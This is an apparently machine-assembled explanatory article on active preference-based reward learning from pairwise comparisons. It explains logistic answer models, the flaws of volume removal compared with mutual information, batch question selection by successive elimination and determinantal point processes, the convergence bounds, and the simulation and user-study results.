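# Choosing Comparison Questions in Batches and Coping with Mistaken Answers in Active Reward Learning

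## How a reward function is learned from comparisons, one question at a time

Active reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program estimates what a person wants by choosing questions to ask them. The program estimates a reward function, which gives every possible behaviour of a machine a number, higher for behaviours the person likes better. Planning software can then search for the behaviour with the highest number. Much of the work comes from robotics, and the program usually asks comparison questions. It shows the person two behaviours, such as two ways for a car to overtake, and the person says which is better.

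Asking somebody to demonstrate a task or score each behaviour is a more obvious way to find out what they want than asking for comparisons. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) argued in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that both are often too hard. Few people can steer a robot arm with many joints through a good motion, and few can say what numerical reward a motion deserves. A post by the Stanford AI Lab gives the example of watching a robot grasp an object and rating the grasp from 0 to 10. Most people would find it easier to say which of two grasps was better.

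The drawback of comparisons is that a choice between two options yields at most one bit of information, as *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) points out, and badly chosen questions yield far less. Sadigh and colleagues therefore had the program construct each question to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible, then use the answer to construct the next one. In a simulated driving task, their method converged on the right reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct them. Most later methods start from this loop.

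### From two trajectories to an answer

A trajectory, written ξ, is one recorded behaviour: a finite sequence of states and actions. The program does not work with the raw recording. It computes a short list of features φ(ξ), numbers that summarise what a person might care about. For a car these could be its distance from the centre of the lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from the nearest other vehicle. The reward is then a weighted sum,

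R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ),

where the reward weights w are the unknown numbers that say how much the person cares about each feature. To learn the reward function is to learn w.

The linear form is a restriction because a designer normally picks the features by hand, and the program cannot learn preferences about anything those features leave out. The Stanford post calls the assumption mild because the features could come from a neural network, but it also lists learning the features as future work.

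Because the reward is linear in the features, a comparison between ξ_A and ξ_B depends only on the feature difference ψ = φ(ξ_A) − φ(ξ_B). A person who never errs prefers ξ_A exactly when w · ψ is positive. For example, a driver might care only about speed (weight 0.6) and closeness to other cars (weight −0.8). If ξ_A is 1 unit faster than ξ_B but 2 units closer to other cars, then w · ψ = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so the driver prefers ξ_B.

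Error-free answers would turn learning into geometry. Each answer would cut the space of weight vectors with a flat plane through the origin and discard everything on one side, and the surviving region would shrink with every cut. People are not that reliable, so the methods assume an answer model, a probability for each answer given the weights. Write I = +1 for "the first is better" and I = −1 for "the second is better". Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, use the standard logistic form:

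P(I | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−I w · ψ)).

The driver above would choose the second trajectory with probability 0.73 and the first with probability 0.27. Under the model, if the two trajectories were worth the same to her, she would choose each with probability 0.5. If one were worth much more, she would almost certainly choose it, so most errors occur when the trajectories are close in value.

Doubling every weight in w doesn't change which option an error-free person prefers, so Bıyık and Sadigh restrict w to length at most 1. Under the logistic model, though, a longer w makes the person more likely to choose the option with the higher reward. The cap on length, together with the units of the features, therefore limits how reliable the program can assume the person is. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) scale each feature to unit variance under random actions and mention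 an extra temperature parameter that would let the program adjust the assumed noise directly.

### Updating the belief

The program keeps a belief, a probability distribution p(w) over reward weights. After each answer it applies Bayes' rule:

p(w | I) ∝ P(I | w) p(w).

After each answer, the program multiplies the probability of every candidate weight vector by the probability of that answer under that vector, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose only two candidates remain, equally likely, and the person answers "first" to a question where that answer has probability 0.9 under one candidate and 0.1 under the other. The products are 0.45 and 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1.

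No such simple sum is available when the space of weights is continuous, because the belief has no standard shape. The usual remedy is to represent the belief by a sample of weight vectors drawn with a Metropolis algorithm. At each step, the algorithm proposes a vector near the current one. It moves there if the belief is higher, and otherwise moves with probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the current one. In the long run it visits each region in proportion to the belief, and because it uses only ratios, it doesn't require the rescaling constant. Bıyık and Sadigh use an adaptive version, which adjusts its proposals to the points already visited, and they draw 1,000 vectors each time.

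To speed the sampling up they also replace the logistic curve with a clipped approximation,

P(I | w) ≈ min(1, exp(I w · ψ)).

Candidates that agree with the answer keep all their weight, and candidates that disagree lose more of it the more strongly they disagree. For the driver above, the clipped value is 1 for the expected answer and 0.37 for the other. These add up to more than 1, so the function is no longer strictly a probability distribution over answers, which changes the result of one important argument about how to score questions.

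### Measuring how much the program has learned

To compare methods, researchers simulate a person with known weights w_true, let the program question this simulated person, and check how close it gets. The alignment score m is the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the estimate ŵ:

m = (w_true · ŵ) / (‖w_true‖ ‖ŵ‖).

A value of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. If the driver's true weights are (0.6, −0.8) and the program has learned (0.8, −0.6), m is 0.96. The score ignores the vectors' lengths, so it measures the trade-offs the person makes but not how consistently she answers.

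Papers compute it in two ways. Bıyık and Sadigh take ŵ to be the average of the belief, while *Asking Easy Questions* computes the cosine for each of 100 sampled vectors and averages the results. The two methods can give quite different scores. If a belief is split evenly between two directions, 60 degrees to either side of the truth, its average points in the true direction, so it scores 1 by the first method but only 0.5 by the second. Scores from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

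A high cosine is also only a proxy for good behaviour, since two different weight vectors can lead a planner to the same trajectory. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* describes an alternative measure, the reward that a trajectory planned with the learned weights earns under the true weights, relative to the best achievable. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, acknowledge criticism of the alignment score and add a third measure, the probability that the learned model assigns to comparisons held out from training. This measure doesn't require the true weights, so it can be used with real people.

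### Two ways to score a question

Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable (NP-hard), so in practice the program chooses greedily. It scores each candidate question under the current belief, asks the highest-scoring one, and repeats the process.

Sadigh and colleagues scored questions by volume removal. "Volume" here is the total mass of the belief before rescaling, and the score is the least mass that the question can be expected to remove, whichever answer comes:

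min { E[1 − P(I = +1 | w)], E[1 − P(I = −1 | w)] },

where E is the average over the current belief. Taking the smaller of the two guards against a question that would be very revealing if the person gave one answer and nearly useless if she gave the other.

The alternative is mutual information, the expected fall, in bits, in uncertainty about the reward. It compares the entropy of the belief (the standard measure of uncertainty, written H) before the answer with its expected entropy afterwards. *Asking Easy Questions* rewrites this in a more revealing form:

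mutual information = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

The first term is the program's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the program had her exact weights, which comes from her own indecision. A good question has a large first term and a small second one, meaning that the program cannot predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

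In the earlier example with two equally likely candidates, the answer is "first" with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. Averaged over the candidates, each answer has probability 0.5, so either answer removes half the mass and the volume removal score is 0.5. For mutual information, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90/10 choice, so the score is 0.53 bits.

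If the program shows the same trajectory twice, the person can only guess, so both candidates give each answer probability 0.5. Either answer reduces each candidate's mass from 0.5 to 0.25. The total mass falls by half, so volume removal is again 0.5, but rescaling restores the original belief exactly. Mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

The reason is easy to see once one notices that, under the logistic model, the volume removed by an answer is simply one minus the overall probability of that answer. The score depends only on how unpredictable the answer is, and it makes no difference whether the answer is unpredictable because the program is ignorant or because the person is guessing. Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that a question made of identical trajectories attains the maximum possible volume removal, and that the same question has the lowest possible mutual information. (They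 use the expected removal where Sadigh and colleagues use the smaller of the two, but with two answers both scores peak at an even split.)

This failure comes from the logistic model. If the score uses the clipped approximation instead, a question with two identical trajectories removes nothing, because w · ψ = 0 for every candidate and the clipped value is 1 for both answers. The table shows this calculation for the two candidates. It also includes a near tie, in which the trajectories differ in reward by only 0.1 and the one with the higher reward under one candidate has the lower reward under the other.

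| Question | Chance of "first" under each candidate | Volume removal, logistic | Volume removal, clipped | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.53 bits |
| Near tie | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.002 bits |
| Identical pair | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits |

Near ties are the more serious problem in practice, since a programmer can easily forbid identical pairs. *Asking Easy Questions* describes a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely at the start. Asking whether 4.9 is better than 5.1 would split the possibilities in half, but nobody can answer that question reliably.

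### Does the choice of score matter?

Volume removal has a good record despite this flaw, and Bıyık and colleagues suggest in the 2019 paper that imperfect optimisation is the reason. The score has many local peaks, and a search that gets stuck on one of them may find a useful question and never reach the useless one that scores best. The clipped approximation would have given further protection in any program that used it for scoring as well as for sampling.

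They then compared the two scores using 100 simulated people in each of four tasks: an abstract linear system, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm reaching among obstacles. Mutual information raised the alignment score faster in all four. It also led to fewer wrong answers from the simulated people, especially on the early questions. The set-up may have put volume removal at some disadvantage, because the program picked each question from a fixed pool of 500,000 random ones. A search through a fixed pool cannot get stuck on a local peak, and by their own account, getting stuck was what had kept volume removal useful. An appendix covers runs without the pool.

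Smaller tests with real people gave similar results. Fifteen people did the driving and tossing simulations, and twelve worked with the Fetch robot. Each answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. In all three tasks, people rated the mutual-information questions as easier. In driving and tossing, they were also significantly less likely to say they could not tell the options apart, and at the end they preferred the behaviour the program learned from those questions.

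Allowing the answer "about equal" also helps volume removal. The model then includes the smallest difference the person can perceive, and an identical pair is no longer the best question because the program can predict the answer "about equal" fairly often. With the setting used in the simulations, an identical pair still scores close to the maximum (0.64 compared with 0.67, by the paper's formula), and mutual information still performed better than volume removal.

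Mutual information takes no more computation than volume removal, to within a constant factor, so there is little reason to prefer volume removal today, and Biyik and colleagues adopted mutual information in their 2024 work. Ignoring sampling error, a program that greedily picks the most informative question from a finite set each time gathers at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information in the best sequence if it may ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. About three times as many are enough for 95 per cent. With mutual information, the program can also weigh each question against the burden of asking it, such as the person's time, and should stop once no remaining question is worth that burden.

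As *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) observes, however, both scores are designed to reduce uncertainty about the parameters of the reward function. A program that uses either one can therefore ask questions to estimate a weight that would never change what the robot does.

### Why the person has to wait

Each answer changes the belief, so the old sample of weight vectors is out of date and the Metropolis algorithm must run again before the next question. Every step of that run evaluates the belief, which now contains one factor for each answer so far.

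The program then searches for a question. In the original method, it constructs two trajectories from the same initial state, choosing every action in both, rather than picking from a list. For a robot arm with seven controls, recorded over 20 time steps, it must set 2 × 20 × 7 = 280 numbers, plus those that describe the initial state. For each setting it tries, it has to simulate both trajectories, compute ψ and average the score over the whole sample of weights. It looks for a better score with a quasi-Newton method, which uses the slopes at successive points to choose the next step and can stop at a local peak that is far from the best. Biyik and colleagues blame this kind of failure for the poor results of the one-at-a-time method in two of their tasks, tossing and a simulated moon landing.

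The best next question depends on the person's last answer, so the program can't start choosing it until she has answered. It could instead prepare a question for each possible answer while she is still watching the trajectories, but the number of cases doubles with every further question it looks ahead. For the same reason, several people with the same preferences can't answer different questions at the same time. In simulated tasks, the wait was about half a minute to three minutes per question, and Biyik and colleagues report that participants in an earlier user study complained about the speed.

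One solution is to choose several questions at once, so that a single round of sampling and scoring serves them all. But the program must then pick the later questions before it has the answers to the earlier ones, and the questions that score highest individually tend to be similar.

The other problem is that people sometimes give false answers, which contradict their own reward function. Choosing questions by mutual information reduces the number of false answers by avoiding close calls, but it can only avoid errors that the answer model predicts. Bıyık and colleagues name the accuracy of that model as the main limitation of their 2019 method. In the logistic model, the probability of an error falls toward zero as the difference in reward between the trajectories grows. But a person who misreads the screen, loses concentration or presses the wrong button can also get an easy question wrong,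 and these errors shift the belief furthest in the wrong direction.

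## Four rules for choosing a batch of questions

The batch size, k, is the number of questions that a program chooses before the person answers any of them. Bıyık and Sadigh used k = 10 for most of their experiments in 2018. With that setting, the person waits once, answers ten questions in a row, and waits again while the program updates its belief with all ten answers. Several people with the same preferences can also split a batch and answer at the same time.

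Asking questions in batches usually takes more questions in total than asking them one at a time, and how many more depends on how well the program chooses each batch.

### Why the best single questions make a poor batch

The simplest approach is to score every candidate question and take the k with the highest scores. But each score measures how much the program would learn from asking that question alone, so the top k may all be versions of one question. If a question scores well because the program's estimate of how a driver trades speed against distance from other cars is uncertain, slight variations on that question will score well for the same reason.

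The earlier example with two equally likely candidates shows how much this wastes. The person answers "first" with probability 0.9 under one candidate and 0.1 under the other, so one answer yields 0.53 bits. If the batch contains this question twice and the person answers each copy independently, both answers are "first" with probability (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, both are "second" with probability 0.41, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 0.09. The entropy of the pair of answers is 1.68 bits. Subtracting the 2 × 0.47 = 0.94 bits that come from the person's inconsistency leaves 0.74 bits of information about the weights. The second copy adds only 0.21 bits, about 40 per cent of what the first gave.

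Adding up the separate scores would have given 1.06 bits, which is impossible because a program deciding between two equally likely candidates has only 1 bit to learn.

Questions about unrelated matters don't overlap in this way. Suppose it is uncertain whether the driver cares about speed and, independently, whether she minds being close to other cars. The program can ask one question about each. If both questions are as clear as the one above, the two answers together give the full 1.06 bits.

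The value of a copy also depends on how reliable the answers are. If the person never made a mistake, her second answer would repeat the first and add nothing. If the options were so close that she gave the more likely answer only 60 per cent of the time, the first answer would yield 0.029 bits and the second 0.028, because the first would barely reduce the program's uncertainty. Asking again can therefore be a sensible way to check an unreliable answer, but it adds little when the person can answer the question reliably.

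The same problem affects other kinds of active learning. In *BatchBALD*, Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) studied a program that chooses images for a person to label. They filled its pool with three slightly different copies of each handwritten digit and had it request ten labels at a time. When it simply took the ten images with the highest mutual information, it learned more slowly than when it picked images at random.

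### Why the program cannot search for the best batch

The obvious remedy is to score whole batches instead of single questions. Biyik and colleagues define the best batch as the one whose k answers would together reduce uncertainty about the weights the most. In the 2018 paper, which scores single questions by volume removal, the target is the batch whose answers are jointly hardest to predict.

Bıyık and Sadigh must mean this uncertainty to be measured under the current belief, although the formula in their 2018 paper writes it as an entropy conditional on w. Read strictly, that entropy is the uncertainty that remains once the weights are known. Under the answer model, each answer depends only on the weights and its own question, so with the weights known, the answers would be independent and overlap between questions would make no difference. But Bıyık and Sadigh say that the answers are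 not independent.

Finding the exact best batch is impractical under either definition. Even if the program first narrows the pool to 200 promising questions, it can form about 2.25 × 10^16 batches of ten. A computer that scored a million batches a second would need about 700 years to try them all. Scoring a batch also takes much more computation than scoring a single question, since ten answers can combine in 2^10 = 1,024 ways.

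Kirsch and colleagues approximate the best batch with far less computation by building it one item at a time, each time adding the item that most increases the batch's joint mutual information. With 200 candidates and ten places, this takes 200 + 199 + … + 191 = 1,955 evaluations. They proved that the resulting batch always has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the information in the best one. In the example above, this procedure would give the copy a value of 0.21 bits once the original was in the batch, and would choose any other question that added more.

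Joint scoring can still pick similar items. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) describes a simple two-class problem where this happens, and attributes it to a failure to separate the program's ignorance from noise in the labels. This fits the 60 per cent example, where a copy is worth almost as much as the original. It is debatable whether picking similar items is a fault, since repeating a noisy question does yield new information, though very little per answer.

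Bıyık and Sadigh reduce computation by scoring each question once, on its own, and then using the distance between questions to estimate how much they overlap.

### Narrowing the pool and picking ten

Under all four rules, the program creates 500,000 random pairs of trajectories before the first question, computes the feature difference ψ for each pair, and keeps this pool for the whole session. The original method instead constructs each question from scratch. Because small changes to a trajectory barely change the score, running that search ten times could easily return ten nearly identical questions. A fixed pool avoids this problem.

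For each batch, the program samples from the current belief, scores every question in the pool, and keeps the 200 best. This shortlist prevents a batch of varied but uninformative questions, which would be as wasteful as a batch of copies. The rules differ only in how they pick ten questions from the 200.

Greedy selection picks the ten questions with the highest scores. This would be the right choice if the answers were independent, but they are not. Kirsch and colleagues use a procedure that is also called greedy, but theirs takes account of the questions already in the batch.

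Medoid selection groups similar questions and takes one from each group. The program treats each ψ as a point and divides the 200 points into ten clusters by straight-line distance. From each cluster it takes the medoid, the member with the smallest average distance to the other members. The better-known k-means algorithm would use the average of each cluster instead, but no pair of trajectories may produce exactly that average, and even if one did, the question might have a low score.

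Boundary medoid selection is meant to spread the batch out further. The program first finds the convex hull of the shortlist, which in two dimensions is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. It discards every point inside the hull, clusters those on the boundary, and takes the medoid of each cluster as before. In an illustration with 16 questions and two features, seven points lie on the boundary and the program picks five of them.

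Discarding the interior may also help by removing pairs of trajectories that are hard to tell apart. The order of the two trajectories in a random pair is arbitrary, so the shortlist should lie roughly evenly around the origin. Points near the origin, where the feature differences are small, should therefore fall in the interior. The restriction matters less as the number of features grows, because in many dimensions most points in a small set lie on its boundary.

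In successive elimination, the program finds the two closest questions in the shortlist, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats this until the shortlist has gone from 200 questions to ten. This is the only one of the three distance-based rules that uses the scores again after the shortlist is made.

For example, suppose the shortlist has three questions, with scores of 1, 0.95 and 0.7 in arbitrary units of information, and k = 2. The first two questions are nearly identical, and the third is about something else.

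- With greedy selection, the program takes the two questions that score 1 and 0.95.
- With successive elimination, it finds that these two are the closest pair and drops the one that scores 0.95. Two questions remain, with scores of 1 and 0.7.

The greedy batch has the higher total, 1.95 against 1.7. But if the near-copy adds only 40 per cent of its score, as in the earlier calculation, the greedy batch is worth about 1.38. The other batch is still worth 1.7 if its two questions don't overlap. Medoid selection would also take the third question, but it might pair it with either of the other two, because both are equally central in their cluster of two and the rule doesn't use their scores.

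Successive elimination can also go wrong. If the third question scored only 0.1, the program would still keep it, because the other two would still be the closest pair. The batch would then be worth 1.1, less than the greedy batch. The program compares scores only within the closest pair, so it can keep a weak question that is far from all the others. The rule relies on the shortlist to keep weak questions out.

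All three rules that use straight-line distance can also treat the same question as two very different ones. Swapping the two trajectories in a question changes ψ to −ψ, which lies on the opposite side of the origin, but the question still reveals the same information. A program could avoid this by measuring the distance to both ψ and −ψ and using the smaller value.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

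Bıyık and Sadigh compare greedy selection and successive elimination with the best possible adaptive strategy, which chooses each question using all previous answers. They prove that, for any small number ε, both rules remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as this strategy after asking k ln(1/ε) times as many questions.

The proof builds on Sadigh and colleagues' result for single questions, which has the same form without the factor k. Such results depend on diminishing returns, meaning that asking a question later, after more answers have come in, never makes it more valuable on average. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) proves a general version.

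Suppose the ideal strategy needs n questions. At any point, some available question must close, in expectation, at least 1/n of the remaining gap between the program and the ideal strategy, since otherwise n questions could not close all of it. The highest-scoring question does at least as well. After ℓ such questions, at most (1 − 1/n)^ℓ of the original gap remains, which is no more than e^(−ℓ/n). If ℓ = n ln(1/ε), this last bound equals ε.

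Bıyık and Sadigh extend the result to batches by observing that greedy selection and successive elimination always include the highest-scoring question. Greedy selection takes it first, and successive elimination never removes it because the program drops a question only when another has a higher score. Under both rules, the batch therefore includes the question the program would have asked if it were choosing one at a time. The proof then assumes the worst case, in which the other k − 1 questions remove no volume. The medoid rules have no such guarantee because they can leave out the highest-scoring question.

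This makes the bound k times looser than the one for single questions. Suppose the ideal strategy needs 20 questions. A program that asks the best question each time is sure to reach 95 per cent of the ideal strategy's result within about 60. With batches of ten, the theorem guarantees the same result within about 600 questions, or 60 batches. The program would have the same guarantee if it asked only the best question in each batch, so the theorem shows no benefit from batching. It also gives no reason to prefer successive elimination to greedy selection, since a batch of one good question and nine copies of it would meet the same bound.

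The guarantee also assumes that the random pool contains a question as good as any in the continuous space of trajectories. It assumes that people make mistakes exactly as the logistic model predicts and that the program updates its belief with that same model, so the proof ignores the error from the clipped approximation. The proof also ignores errors from representing the belief by a finite sample of weights and from imperfect optimisation.

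Some of these could be relaxed. *Adaptive Submodularity* shows that if the program always finds a question worth at least half as much as the best one, it needs at most twice as many questions for the same guarantee, and the same holds for other factors. A somewhat imperfect pool or search would therefore loosen the bound but not invalidate it.

A more serious problem is that the theorem is about volume and assumes the exact logistic model. Under that model, questions that compare two identical trajectories score best, so a program could ask only such questions, satisfy the guarantee and learn nothing about the person.

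Stronger guarantees for batches exist. Chen and Krause (2013) proved in *Near-optimal Batch Mode Active Learning and Adaptive Submodular Optimization* that, for problems with diminishing returns, a simple greedy strategy is competitive with the best batch strategy, and in some cases even with a strategy that asks one question at a time. Such a proof has to account for what the whole batch contributes, which the 2018 proof avoids.

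### How the rules compared in simulation

The case for the more complicated rules therefore rests on experiments. The cleanest comparison used an artificial linear system in which the program sets the features of each trajectory directly. This avoids the difficulties of simulating a robot, and random trajectories cover the feature space evenly. The simulated person made mistakes according to the logistic model. Bıyık and Sadigh averaged the alignment score over ten runs.

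For a given number of questions, asking one at a time worked best and random questions worked worst. From best to worst, the batch rules were successive elimination, boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection. All three distance-based rules were significantly better than greedy selection (p < 0.05), and successive elimination was significantly better than medoid selection. The evidence for the other differences was weaker (p < 0.13).

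These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the tests pooled nine checkpoints from each of the ten runs, and scores from the same run are closely related. The ranking of the four rules is better supported. Biyik and colleagues found the same overall ranking in 2024, with 100 simulated people per task.

The 2018 experiments also covered five simulated tasks: driving, landing a spacecraft, driving a car up a hill, swimming and tossing an object into a basket. The differences between the batch rules were harder to see in these tasks, and successive elimination was clearly ahead only in the hill and tossing tasks.

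In all five tasks the simulated person knew the true weights and never made a mistake, although the program still assumed that she might. This favours rules that avoid repetition, because repeating a question adds no information when the answers are always correct. The results also don't show how the rules would perform with mistaken answers. Only the tests on the linear system included errors, and those errors followed the same model that the program used.

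### Where the time savings come from

The savings in computing time were large in all five tasks. The table gives the average number of seconds the program took to produce each question.

| Task | One question at a time | Batches of ten, range over the four rules | Speed-up with successive elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 | 5.3–5.7 | 14 times |
| Moon landing | 177.4 | 4.1–4.2 | 43 times |
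| Hill climbing | 96.4 | 3.8–4.0 | 25 times |
| Swimming | 188.9 | 3.8–4.1 | 46 times |
| Tossing | 149.3 | 3.8–4.3 | 38 times |

In a post about the work, Bıyık and Sadigh describe this as a speed-up of 15 to 50 times. For 150 questions about driving, it would cut the total computing time from about 3 hours 20 minutes to about 14 minutes. The person still waits between batches, because a batch of ten takes 40 seconds to a minute to prepare, at about 4 to 6 seconds per question.

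The four rules took almost the same time, which suggests that picking ten questions from the shortlist takes very little time. Nearly all the time must go to sampling the belief and scoring the pool, which all four rules require. Greedy selection therefore has no practical speed advantage.

However, the comparison with single questions is not entirely fair. The one-at-a-time program ran a continuous optimisation to construct each question, while the batch programs chose from a pool whose feature differences they had computed in advance. Some of the speed-up comes from using this pool. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge this, but argue that a one-at-a-time program with a pool would still be slow because it would have to sample the belief and search the pool again for every question.

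Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much each change contributed to the speedup. Greedy selection scores the whole pool and takes the top ten questions, so taking only the top one would require almost as much work. In the driving task, greedy selection averaged 5.4 seconds per question, or about 54 seconds per batch. A program that chose one question at a time from the same pool would therefore need about 54 seconds per question, compared with 79 when it constructs each question from scratch. In the swimming task, the corresponding times are 38 and 189 seconds. By this estimate, batching made selection ten times faster in both tasks, and using a pool made it faster by another factor of about 1.5 in driving and 5 in swimming.

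The pool can also affect the quality of the questions. Bıyık and Sadigh expect that one-at-a-time learning would need more questions if it used a pool, because it could no longer adjust each trajectory freely, but the pool avoids the problem of local peaks. In the moon landing and tossing tasks, the batch methods learned more from the same number of questions, which would be surprising if batching were the only difference.

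A larger batch reduces the computing time per question but makes the later questions in each batch less well targeted. Bıyık and Sadigh kept the batch size k fixed throughout a session but suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later. Early answers change the program's belief most, so choosing questions without waiting for those answers does the most harm.

### Ten people and 3,000 answers

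Bıyık and Sadigh also tested successive elimination with ten people, aged 18 to 53, none of whom had used the simulators before. Each person answered 150 questions about driving and 150 about tossing, in batches of ten. They were told to aim for safe and efficient driving, and in the tossing task they could choose which of two baskets they preferred.

The learned driving preferences were similar for most people, and about 70 questions were enough to produce sensible steering when the researchers fixed the car's speed. The tossing preferences varied more and took about 100 questions to learn. Three people preferred the nearer basket. Others preferred the farther one but disagreed about misses. Some thought landing in the nearer basket was better than landing in neither, while others preferred a long throw that missed both, because it was an attempt at the farther basket.

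The study shows that the method can learn different preferences from real answers, but it doesn't show that successive elimination is better than the alternatives. People answered only questions chosen by successive elimination, so their answers can't be compared with answers to questions chosen by another rule or at random. The researchers judged from the resulting behaviour whether learning had converged, and they had no true weights to compare with the learned ones.

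The program remained less certain about some people than others. A few were unsure how to compare tosses that landed between the two baskets, a kind of hesitation that the logistic model describes. The program was also less certain about two of the drivers. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the second saw some collisions as near misses and thought them acceptable for the sake of speed. If a person sees a near miss where the simulator records a collision, her answer may be false even though the choice seemed easy to her.

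## Choosing a varied batch with determinantal point processes

Successive elimination, the best of the four older rules, can keep a weak question just because no other question is near it. Biyik and colleagues instead give every possible batch a number that rises with the scores of its questions and falls with their similarity. The number comes from a determinantal point process (DPP), a probability distribution over subsets that gives higher probability to sets of dissimilar items.

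Bıyık and Sadigh noticed that successive elimination resembles another random process in which nearby points tend to exclude each other. This led Bıyık, Anari and colleagues to try DPPs on the same problem in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019). The 2024 paper develops the method for reward learning and tests it more thoroughly.

### From similarity to the probability of a batch

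The program starts from the usual shortlist of 200 high-scoring questions and measures how similar each question is to every other:

S_ij = exp(−‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖² / 2σ²).

The similarity is 1 if the feature differences are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, on a scale set by the constant σ. In the earlier pool of three questions, suppose the first and second are about a third of σ apart, which gives them a similarity of 0.95. Suppose also that the third is a little over 2σ from each of them, which gives a similarity of 0.1.

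Biyik and colleagues set σ to the expected distance between nearest neighbours when k points are scattered at random in a cube with sides of length 1 and one dimension per feature. This makes sense only if the feature differences also spread over a range of about 1. *Diversity-Aware Active Learning Builds Materials Datasets for Current and Future Objectives* (2026) uses the same similarity formula to choose materials for study, but first rescales the features to a common range. Without a step like this, measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres would change which questions count as similar.

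Next, the program multiplies each similarity by the information scores q of the two questions. The result is a table of numbers called the kernel:

L_ij = q_i S_ij q_j.

The probability of a batch A is then proportional to the determinant of L_A, the part of the kernel that concerns the questions in A. For a batch of two, the determinant is

L_11 L_22 − L_12² = q_1² q_2² (1 − S_12²).

The first factors grow with the scores, and the last factor shrinks to zero as the questions become identical. The three questions had scores of 1, 0.95 and 0.7. The possible batches of two compare as follows.

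| Batch | Similarity | Determinant | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.95 | 0.088 | 9% |
| First and third | 0.1 | 0.485 | 48% |
| Second and third | 0.1 | 0.438 | 43% |

The two near-copies have the highest scores but are by far the least likely batch.

Geometrically, each question can be drawn as an arrow whose length is its score, with a smaller angle between arrows for more similar questions. The determinant for two questions is the square of the area of the parallelogram their arrows span. The first two arrows are 18 degrees apart and span a thin parallelogram, while the first and third are 84 degrees apart and span almost a rectangle. For larger batches, the area becomes a volume in more dimensions.

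The determinant also handles the case that successive elimination got wrong. If the third question scored only 0.1, its determinant with the first would be 0.01, and the near-copies would be chosen instead, with 0.088. The third question needs a score of about 0.30 to be chosen. If the near-copy adds 40 per cent of its score, as in the earlier calculation, the third question is the better choice only if it scores above 0.38. The determinant is a reasonable guide here but not an exact one, because the program never calculates how much information the questions give jointly.

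One reason for the gap is that similarity depends only on the distance between questions, not on how reliably the person can answer them. An exact copy of a question always makes the determinant zero, even when the person could easily answer either way and a second answer would be almost as useful as the first. So a program that uses this kernel will not repeat a question within a batch to check an unreliable answer. Like the older distance-based rules, the kernel may also treat a question as a different one if its two trajectories are swapped.

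### Why the program looks for the most probable batch

A DPP is a probability distribution over batches. Biyik and colleagues have the program look for the most probable batch, called the mode of the distribution, rather than draw one at random. In the example, a random draw would return the two near-copies 9 per cent of the time.

The mode also takes less time to approximate than a random draw. The sampling method that Bıyık and colleagues describe in the 2019 paper first finds a highly probable batch, then swaps items in and out many times to make the result properly random. To approximate the mode, a program can stop after the first stage. Bıyık and colleagues compared the two approaches on artificial data, with a program that learned to sort points into two classes, and found very similar accuracy across 100 runs.

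The general form of the method has one exponent that increases the influence of variety and another that increases the influence of the scores. Using the mode also means that only the score exponent has to be chosen, because the variety exponent raises every batch's probability to the same power and so doesn't change which batch is most probable.

Finding the exact mode is NP-hard. Suppose someone wants to pick ten guests at a party, no two of whom know each other. Each guest gets a score of 1, each pair of acquaintances gets a small positive similarity, and each pair of strangers gets a similarity of 0. The determinant for a group of ten is then 1 if they are all strangers and less than 1 otherwise, so a program that could always find the largest determinant could always solve this puzzle. The puzzle is a standard example of an NP-hard problem when the party and the group can be arbitrarily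 large. Finding the mode is therefore hard for kernels in general, though it is easier for some kernels.

The program therefore builds the batch greedily. It starts with the highest-scoring question, then repeatedly adds whichever question gives the largest determinant together with those already chosen. In the example, it starts with the first question, then adds the third because that gives a determinant of 0.485, compared with 0.088 for the second. This method takes as many comparisons as building a batch by joint mutual information, but each one requires only the determinant of a matrix with at most ten rows and columns, rather than a sum over every combination of answers.

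The greedy method can miss the best batch because it never reconsiders a choice. Suppose the batch holds two questions, and the candidates are one question that scores 1 and two that score 0.95. The top-scoring question has a similarity of 0.5 to each of the others, and their similarity to each other is 0.1. The greedy method takes the top-scoring question first and ends with a determinant of 0.68, but the other two questions together would have given 0.81.

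In theory, the greedy method could find a determinant far smaller than the largest one. For a batch of k questions, it guarantees only that the largest determinant is at most k^O(k) times the one it finds, where O(k) is some constant multiple of k. If that constant were 1, the factor for a batch of ten would be 10 billion. The determinant is a product of ten factors, one for each question added, so this amounts to a factor of ten per question, which is still a weak guarantee.

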